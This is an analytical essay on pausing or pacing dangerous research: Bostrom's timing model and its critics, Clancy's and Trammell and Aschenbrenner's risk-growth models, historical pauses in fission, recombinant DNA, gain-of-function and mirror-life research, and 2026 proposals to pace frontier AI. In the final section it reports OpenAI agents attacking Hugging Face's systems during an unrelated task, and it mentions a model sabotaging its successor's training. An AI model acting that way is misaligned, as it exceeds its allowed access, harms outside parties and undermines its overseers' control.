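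### Hurrying first and pausing late

Safety research may also progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its forerunners. Once developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then several slower years as the easier problems run out. Amodei makes a similar claim about today's models, saying that much safety research could not have started earlier.

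If progress follows that course, a pause is most valuable just before deployment. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts a few months to a few years. In some, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than otherwise, to start the productive period earlier. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The developer should let test results determine how long this pause lasts. In another version of the model, the new system's chance of causing a catastrophe is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the danger by a fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 30% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to keep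 working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

The case for hurrying depends on how likely a later pause is. As in Bostrom's earlier argument about openness, a developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, unless its rivals agree to stop too, and he estimates the current lead at a few months. If competition then forces an immediate launch, hurrying will have brought the danger forward and given up some of the earlier safety research, without the productive pause that was supposed to justify it.

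Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to stop again when it matters. Rules that apply only to some countries or companies may move the work to less careful ones, and an exemption for national security may move it into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, before society has time to adapt to weaker systems. A temporary ban may become permanent, or require enforcement that threatens political freedom.

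These mechanisms are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, so the list cannot show that pauses do more harm than good on average. It is more useful to people designing a pause, as a list of problems to avoid. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Who is counted and who is asked

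The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the welfare of future generations a central concern in the study of human extinction. Häggström cares about those generations and thinks many other people do too, but a calculation that adds up present people's years of life leaves out that concern.

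Häggström also doubts that people want the gamble that Bostrom's calculation supports. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

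In his paper, Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, along with stranger questions such as whether we live in a simulation, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In replies to readers, he has added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström calls the paper's disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions.

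Much of the answer here depends on counting only people alive today. Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies, and governments do give far more weight to living citizens than to people who may exist in a thousand years. But extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would harm them very little. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future people count, very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The choice between m = 2.5% and m = 0.1% in the timing rule reflects the same disagreement about future people.

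Economists who model the choice differently can reach more cautious answers. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a representative person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

### Science as a whole

Scientific progress in general poses a similar problem. It makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help terrorists engineer a deadly virus. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to weigh these effects in a 2023 paper, which he revised in 2024. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year.

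Clancy first illustrates the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as engineered pandemics become possible. From then on, everyone faces an extra chance d each year of dying in one. The parent could delay this "time of perils" by a year, but only by giving up a year of science. The delay would spare the child and the grandchild a risk of d each, so keeping the year of science loses 2d lifetimes on average. Only the grandchild would benefit from that year of science, because its benefits take decades to spread.

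Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. Income matters less than life itself in his calculation, so this improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by only about 0.125%. Life expectancy had been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with 56% of that, which is worth another 0.26%. Science is therefore worth continuing if

2d < 0.125% + 0.26%

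The break-even danger is about 0.19% a year. It is similar in Clancy's full model, which includes everyone and covers a longer period, at about 0.12% to 0.15%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. He estimates from their answers that the extra danger is between 0.002% and 0.04% a year. Even the highest figure is a third of the lower break-even level. On this basis, he finds that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

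That conclusion leaves out human extinction. The experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of 20 about deaths from engineered pandemics, and by a factor of 140 about extinction. If the experts are right, one version of Clancy's model implies that science shouldn't be sped up when the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. Many people would value it far more highly. If the superforecasters are right, scaling the threshold in proportion raises it to about 14,000 years.

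Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record comes from questions settled within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting extinction. The tournament included only 14 experts on biological threats, so their forecasts are also uncertain. Because the two groups disagree so much, Clancy's model can show a funder what the decision depends on but cannot settle it. The Unjournal, which reviews research outside the usual journals, has published an assessment of the paper, *Evaluation 1 of "The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks"* (Hinge, 2024).

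Clancy's calculation is also about biology. He leaves out dangers from AI partly because companies outside the academic system now drive its progress. A public funder that slowed all its grants would give up the health benefits he describes without doing much to slow those companies. But AI still affects his argument, because if it may soon provide good defences against engineered viruses, speeding up biology now could give terrorists such viruses before those defences exist.

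The parent's choice also assumes that a later start to the time of perils means fewer dangerous years. If science eventually ends the danger, for example with better vaccines, a year's pause delays both the start and the end, and people live through the same number of dangerous years. The forecasts give this possibility some support. On Clancy's reading, the experts put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% later in the century.

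### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell, who also made the case for giving later, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can make humanity safer for this reason. They begin with a world in which the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Faster growth shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one.

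Stopping is the worst choice in this model. At a constant danger of 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Going back to a safer time would not help either. The world of 1924 had no nuclear weapons, but humanity would have to live through the Cold War again as it redeveloped.

Faster growth helps only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The danger then rises at first and falls later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, this makes long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption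 falls quickly enough as people get richer, which standard estimates suggest it does.

In their worked example, the danger is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology lets humanity skip a decade in which the yearly danger would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12%. That raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small, and they chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear.

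According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the theory made danger depend on how much people consume, when new technology is the more plausible cause of the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model makes danger depend directly on technology, which they believe answers his objection. Their optimism still depends on governments responding well, and they acknowledge that policy failures could weaken or reverse the result. They cite other researchers who think present policy is far from the best available.

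### When faster growth makes things worse

The argument also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. The hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², which falls over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the total hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. The chance of survival is then 37% if technology stands still (k = 0) and 14% if k = 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the total hazard is infinite and survival is impossible.

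Safety research whose steps must be done one after another is close to this case, because faster capability progress makes the danger arrive sooner without speeding up the protection. The general argument for growth applies better to an AI system that speeds up safety research, medicine and government as much as it speeds up the development of its successor.

Step hazards, the fixed dangers that each new technology carries when someone first develops it, weaken the argument further because speed makes no difference to their total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow the danger per year to rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ, which makes the danger of passing each level proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If progress doubles in speed, each level becomes about 29% less dangerous when ζ is 0.5, stays equally dangerous when ζ is 1, and becomes about 41% more dangerous when ζ is 1.5.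 A value above 1 would make sense if people running many risky experiments at once have less chance to learn from each before they begin the next.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a good policy response makes faster progress safer, because a government that sees more danger takes more precautions. With the values in their worked example, a brief acceleration after precautions have begun lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 5. But this result assumes that one precaution can protect against many experiments. Testing waste water for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area at once, while safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared precautions.

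A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. It adds that faster growth raises the danger from new experiments if that danger rises more than proportionally with their pace. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes this passage but still tells executives that risk "is outrun" and that slowing down is misguided. The paper does not support so broad a conclusion, because the safest growth rate may be above zero but still below the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

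If unequal progress is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to develop protective technologies first, an approach called differential technological development. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could do this for long. He thought useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy seldom keeps them apart for more than about five years. Clancy replies that a lead of several years could be very valuable now if AI may transform the world soon. A five-year lead for vaccines over engineered viruses would have mattered less in von Neumann's time, when there was no reason to expect better defences five years later.

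## Deliberate pauses in physics and biology

Scientists have several times tried to pause a dangerous line of research for a few months or years. What such a pause achieves depends on what triggers it, which work it stops, whether anyone can enforce it, whether people use the time to reduce the danger, and what condition ends it.

The table compares six attempts on these five points. Three of the attempts concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a disease agent a new ability or strengthen one it already has.

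| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Enforcer | Work done meanwhile | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Signs that a chain reaction was possible, with war approaching | Publication only | Nobody in 1939, journal editors in 1940 | Research towards reactors and bombs | Publication would do no harm |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A letter from leading researchers | A few types of experiment | Colleagues, then NIH | A conference on safety rules | Agreement on how to proceed safely |
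| Bird flu laboratories, 2012 | Two studies of how the virus might spread | Similar experiments | The laboratories themselves | Officials wrote funding rules | New guidelines |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Accidents in government laboratories | Gain-of-function work on influenza | The government, as funder | A study of risks and benefits | A finished assessment |
| US funding suspension, 2025–26 | A presidential order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function work | The government, as funder | Officials wrote a policy | A revised policy |
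| Mirror life, since 2024 | A warning from 38 scientists | Making mirror organisms | Funders | Meetings and plans for experiments | Compelling evidence of safety |

### Physicists and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think it too early to act until it was too late. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

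In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium atoms can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

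Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, saying that he might soon send a cable to propose secrecy. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week about his own experiments but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, so in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, so the submission date would prove who had been first, but journals would not print them until it was certain they would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

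Two prominent British physicists supported the proposed pact, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot refused. His team believed in open science and could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had thought up. If rivals published first, the team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also led the French to believe that Americans had already announced the discovery. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead, but the cable that Joliot's team sent in reply mentions the press report.

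On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy. Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

Only two groups were doing the crucial experiment at the time, but each had to trust a rival, and nobody they both respected asked them to. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

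The war led physicists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission in September 1939, but American journals continued. Szilard suggested that the US government pay young physicists extra for staying silent, because someone without a reputation gives up more by not publishing. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing and left secrecy to the scientists. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would show sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

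Fermi's withheld finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor, may have been especially important. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep it quiet, but agreed when the senior physicist George Pegram asked too. Later in 1940, German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can test that, and Germany might have failed to build a bomb anyway.

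The physicists delayed the spread of knowledge without slowing the research, much as OpenAI later did with the staged release of GPT-2. Secrecy made sense when the main danger was that an enemy would build the bomb first, but it did nothing to make the bomb safer.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from a tumour virus to other DNA. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague warned that the virus's genes might get into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

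In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the researchers named only the types they considered most dangerous, which were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

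About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. NIH issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger physical barriers and bacteria that were less able to survive outside the laboratory. One category required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, but the rules that came out of it continued to protect people in later experiments.

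With hindsight, the moratorium delayed research for little gain in safety. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, accepts that the scientists who saw no danger were right. By 2004, researchers had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg defends the moratorium by arguing that nobody had the data to know this in 1974, and that scientists won the public's trust and avoided restrictive laws by raising the alarm themselves. The first point is strong, since people have to judge a precaution by what they knew when they took it, and seven months was a short delay. The second is harder to check, because legislators proposed several laws and passed none, but might have dropped the idea anyway.

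Critics also objected that scientists who wanted to do the research had set the rules for it, and that they had left out biological warfare, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg replies that these were still far off, and that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on the immediate hazard. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it doesn't answer the objection about who set the rules. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that the participants began to draw up guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability. Fear of outside enforcement therefore probably helped the scientists to regulate themselves.

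### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that their teams had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals. NIH had funded both studies to find out how easily the virus might naturally become a greater threat. Critics feared that terrorists could copy the methods or that the virus could escape. In *Dangerous Science*, Rozell (2020) follows the dispute through the first two pauses in the research.

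Leading flu laboratories agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments until new guidelines were in place. In February 2013 the US health department said it would fund them only if they addressed an important public health concern and no safer method could do so. These rules applied to one named type of flu, and officials added a second that summer. A study published in 2014 used a type that the rules did not cover. The University of Wisconsin failed to classify another study as open to misuse, although biosecurity experts agreed that it was.

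Journals were no better at catching dangerous work. In a survey of 155 life science journals, fewer than one in ten had a written policy on research with harmful uses. Over three years, *Nature*'s publisher received 74,000 biology manuscripts. Its editors flagged 28 and rejected none on security grounds. Controlling publication was easier for Breit in 1940 because nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office.

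In 2014, workers at a US government laboratory were accidentally exposed to anthrax, another laboratory contaminated a mild flu sample with a dangerous strain, and officials found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza until it had assessed the risks and benefits.

It paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a study, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon found that most of the research was no riskier than work with natural strains. For a strain as deadly as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, however, it estimated that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. If each such pandemic killed the full 80 million, the average would be between 6,000 and 143,000 deaths a year. Gryphon described the benefits without putting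 a number on them, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk expert who helped plan one of the review meetings, said anyone who expected such a contract to settle what the country should do was "just deluding themselves".

The government lifted the pause in 2017, and in 2018 it let both of the original laboratories resume. Proponents thought the matter was settled, while critics thought the new review process disguised how little had changed. Rozell concludes that researchers were "essentially back where [they] started" in knowing how to assess dangerous work. Scientists at Asilomar had to agree on rules before they resumed, but this pause could end once the assessment was finished, even if it had resolved nothing.

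In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded gain-of-function research that they considered dangerous, at least until officials had revised the policy, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The new policy came out in July 2026 and replaced the suspension with a ban on funding. The U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) requires an independent review body to confirm that doubtful proposals fall outside the ban. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy covers any biological agent, so researchers can no longer avoid it by choosing an unlisted virus.

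In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of these experiments, welcomes the ban and notes that it covers the kind of flu studies that began the dispute. Other specialists told Infection Control Today, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Experts still disagree about how useful the experiments are, a question neither earlier pause resolved. The broader definition also leaves more to reviewers, who must judge whether a proposal could have serious consequences for society.

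### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. The group included Richard Lenski, who started the twelve-flask evolution experiment. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues estimated that making such bacteria was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

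Funders had helped start this research and raise the alarm about it. About 30 biologists and ethicists met in 2019 to suggest daring projects for the NSF, and everyone there liked the idea of mirror bacteria, one participant told Ornes. No immunologist attended. The NSF then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). In the same year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including this one.

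Esvelt took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too and consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could reassure him. Several biologists who had wanted to make mirror cells then changed their minds, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant. Stengers's argument for slow science fits this history well, because the scrutiny came from people with other kinds of knowledge and took about five years.

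The pause that Adamala and colleagues want is narrow. It would ban attempts to make mirror organisms or the complete sets of genes or proteins needed to build one. It would add no restrictions on separate mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and may make good drugs. Stopping there would sacrifice little, because scientists' interest in mirror bacteria is "currently academic" and chemists can already make the useful molecules in other ways, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, in *Risks of mirror bacteria*.

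Scientists disagree about where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop one because it might produce medicines more efficiently. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger altogether. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. Yet the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that he suggested at a workshop in September 2025 that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

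Several funders acted on the warning. The American organisations Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund research towards mirror organisms. In July 2026 the US government used a footnote to add the creation of such organisms to the research it will not fund. Britain's main public funder only listed mirror biology as a subject with a risk of misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but no binding ban exists, and many of the restrictions do not cover private money, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Specialists writing for Think Global Health know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life.

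Much of the case against mirror life is inference. Some sugars, for example, occur in nature in both forms, and immune systems recognise both, so they may also be able to detect mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland that with ordinary laboratory equipment and some funding, scientists could test how immune systems respond. This would not require making a mirror organism. But no experiment short of making one can fully show how it would behave in the wild, so scientists may never get the evidence needed to end the pause. Esvelt would accept an indefinite pause, which is easier to defend here than for most technologies because the benefits of mirror organisms seem so small.

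Zhu and others think it is too early for broad restrictions on a technology so far off. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, answer that there would be few reliable warning signs and that it might be too late to contain mirror life once someone first creates it. Since laws and treaties take years, they want the United States to start on them now and to work openly with China. Another advantage of starting early is that no company or career yet depends on making mirror organisms.

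### Why funders could enforce a pause

NIH enforced the recombinant DNA guidelines without a new law because it funded the great majority of the research and could withdraw its support. Scientists who take a grant accept its conditions, which the funder can change for the next grant much faster than a legislature can act. These conditions also apply abroad, so NIH money gave American officials influence over Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands, where the Dutch government relied on a law about exports that could be used in weapons.

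A funder has much less influence over work that it doesn't pay for. In 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada, funded by a private drug company, published a method for rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Critics raised a similar objection to the one in 2011, fearing that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The American funding pause had covered only certain other viruses, but even a broader one would not have bound a privately funded Canadian laboratory.

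Under the policy of July 2026, institutions that receive federal money must also monitor some of the research that others pay for, and those that break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years. This penalty is a severe threat to universities that depend on NIH grants, but not to companies that have never applied for one. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that banning all such research in the United States would need further legislation.

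Funding conditions are also easy to remove. The US government stopped paying for some gain-of-function research in 2014, resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. Because the policy keeps changing, laboratories cannot plan around it and people who fear the research have no assurance that a pause will last.

### How AI differs

Many more people would have to agree to a pause in AI than in 1939, when two laboratories could probably have kept the main secret for a while. Several companies in the United States and China now train leading AI models, and thousands of researchers know roughly how to do it. The two teams in 1939 could not trust each other to wait a few months, so a larger group of commercial rivals would need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

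Rival AI developers also have much more to lose from a pause than the biologists did. In 1974 no industry depended on recombinant DNA experiments for its income, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium and one of the technique's inventors helped found Genentech in 1976. Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar would succeed on a question that involves economic interests or deep moral conflicts. Frontier AI labs earn their money from the work that a pause would stop. They are also mostly privately financed, so conditions on government research grants would restrain universities but not the leading developers.

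Biologists have to describe their experiments to a public funder before they start, whereas AI companies can keep their plans private. However, training a leading model takes large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a dish of bacteria. An inspector who found a data centre would still need access to its computers, or to the company's staff, to learn what the company was training there.

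Agreement on the danger may be the hardest condition to meet. Physicists agreed once Germany was overrunning France, and many of the mirror life scientists agreed after trying and failing to refute one another. The flu researchers never agreed, even after a long official study. AI researchers are divided too, although some heads of AI companies now call for slower progress. A new study of the risks might therefore change few minds unless sceptics help to choose its questions and say beforehand what would persuade them.

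A mirror organism is also a definite thing that scientists can avoid building, whereas AI systems improve gradually. Developers would have to choose where to stop, and each would prefer a limit that hurt its rivals more. The limit would also have to leave safety researchers with models capable enough to be worth studying. Immunologists can test mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, but if Amodei is right, many questions about AI safety can be answered only by studying very capable models. A useful pause in AI would therefore stop developers from training stronger systems while giving researchers plenty of access and compute to study existing ones.

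## Proposals to pace frontier AI

Pacing means deliberately running research below its maximum speed. In 2026, researchers and some heads of AI companies began proposing specific ways to pace research on the most capable AI systems. Most of these proposals would limit compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run models) because an auditor can count chips more easily than track ideas.

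### From outside critics to company staff

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

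By 2026 people inside the industry were making similar requests. In June a report from Anthropic discussed a pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic thought a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less, so it proposed that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with checks that each had done so.

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories believed that AI might soon automate AI research, with each system helping to build a better one, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to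 slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Shengjia Zhao of Meta added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By then, AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a task that did not call for it. Under Amodei's plan, as the Indian Express describes it, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry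 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. On the 30th of that month Amodei announced that the company would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve alignment. It had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining of Next AI Model by Six Weeks or More* (2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety researchers can use the model during that time.

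Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may advance, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

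Amodei and the forecasters can both be right. The delay affects one training run at one company. That company continues its smaller experiments, and its rivals carry on as before. A company can therefore give up much of its lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Amodei also wants a law requiring every company at or near the frontier to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, accept government-approved testing, and admit independent evaluators. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The government could block a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. Mowshowitz supports much of this, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He adds that evaluators have not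 received all the access that companies promised, partly because that access would expose trade secrets.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. They suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, and OpenAI published figures for its own models over time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

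Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it measures only part of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game it and would shift effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A model could then become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

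### Four ways to slow a company

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose four instruments a government could use. They describe the proposals as tentative and wrote them in about a week.

| Instrument | Example | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company uses its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work |
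| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company each month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A pause is the easiest to enforce, and Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap. The minimum shares leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable. To avoid arguments about which research counts as safety research, auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. A company gains less from disguising capability research as safety research if its rivals can read the work.

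A nine-month lag slows AI research by denying researchers the best tools. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is about a twentieth as long, and the legal minimum Amodei wants is about a quarter to a third as long.

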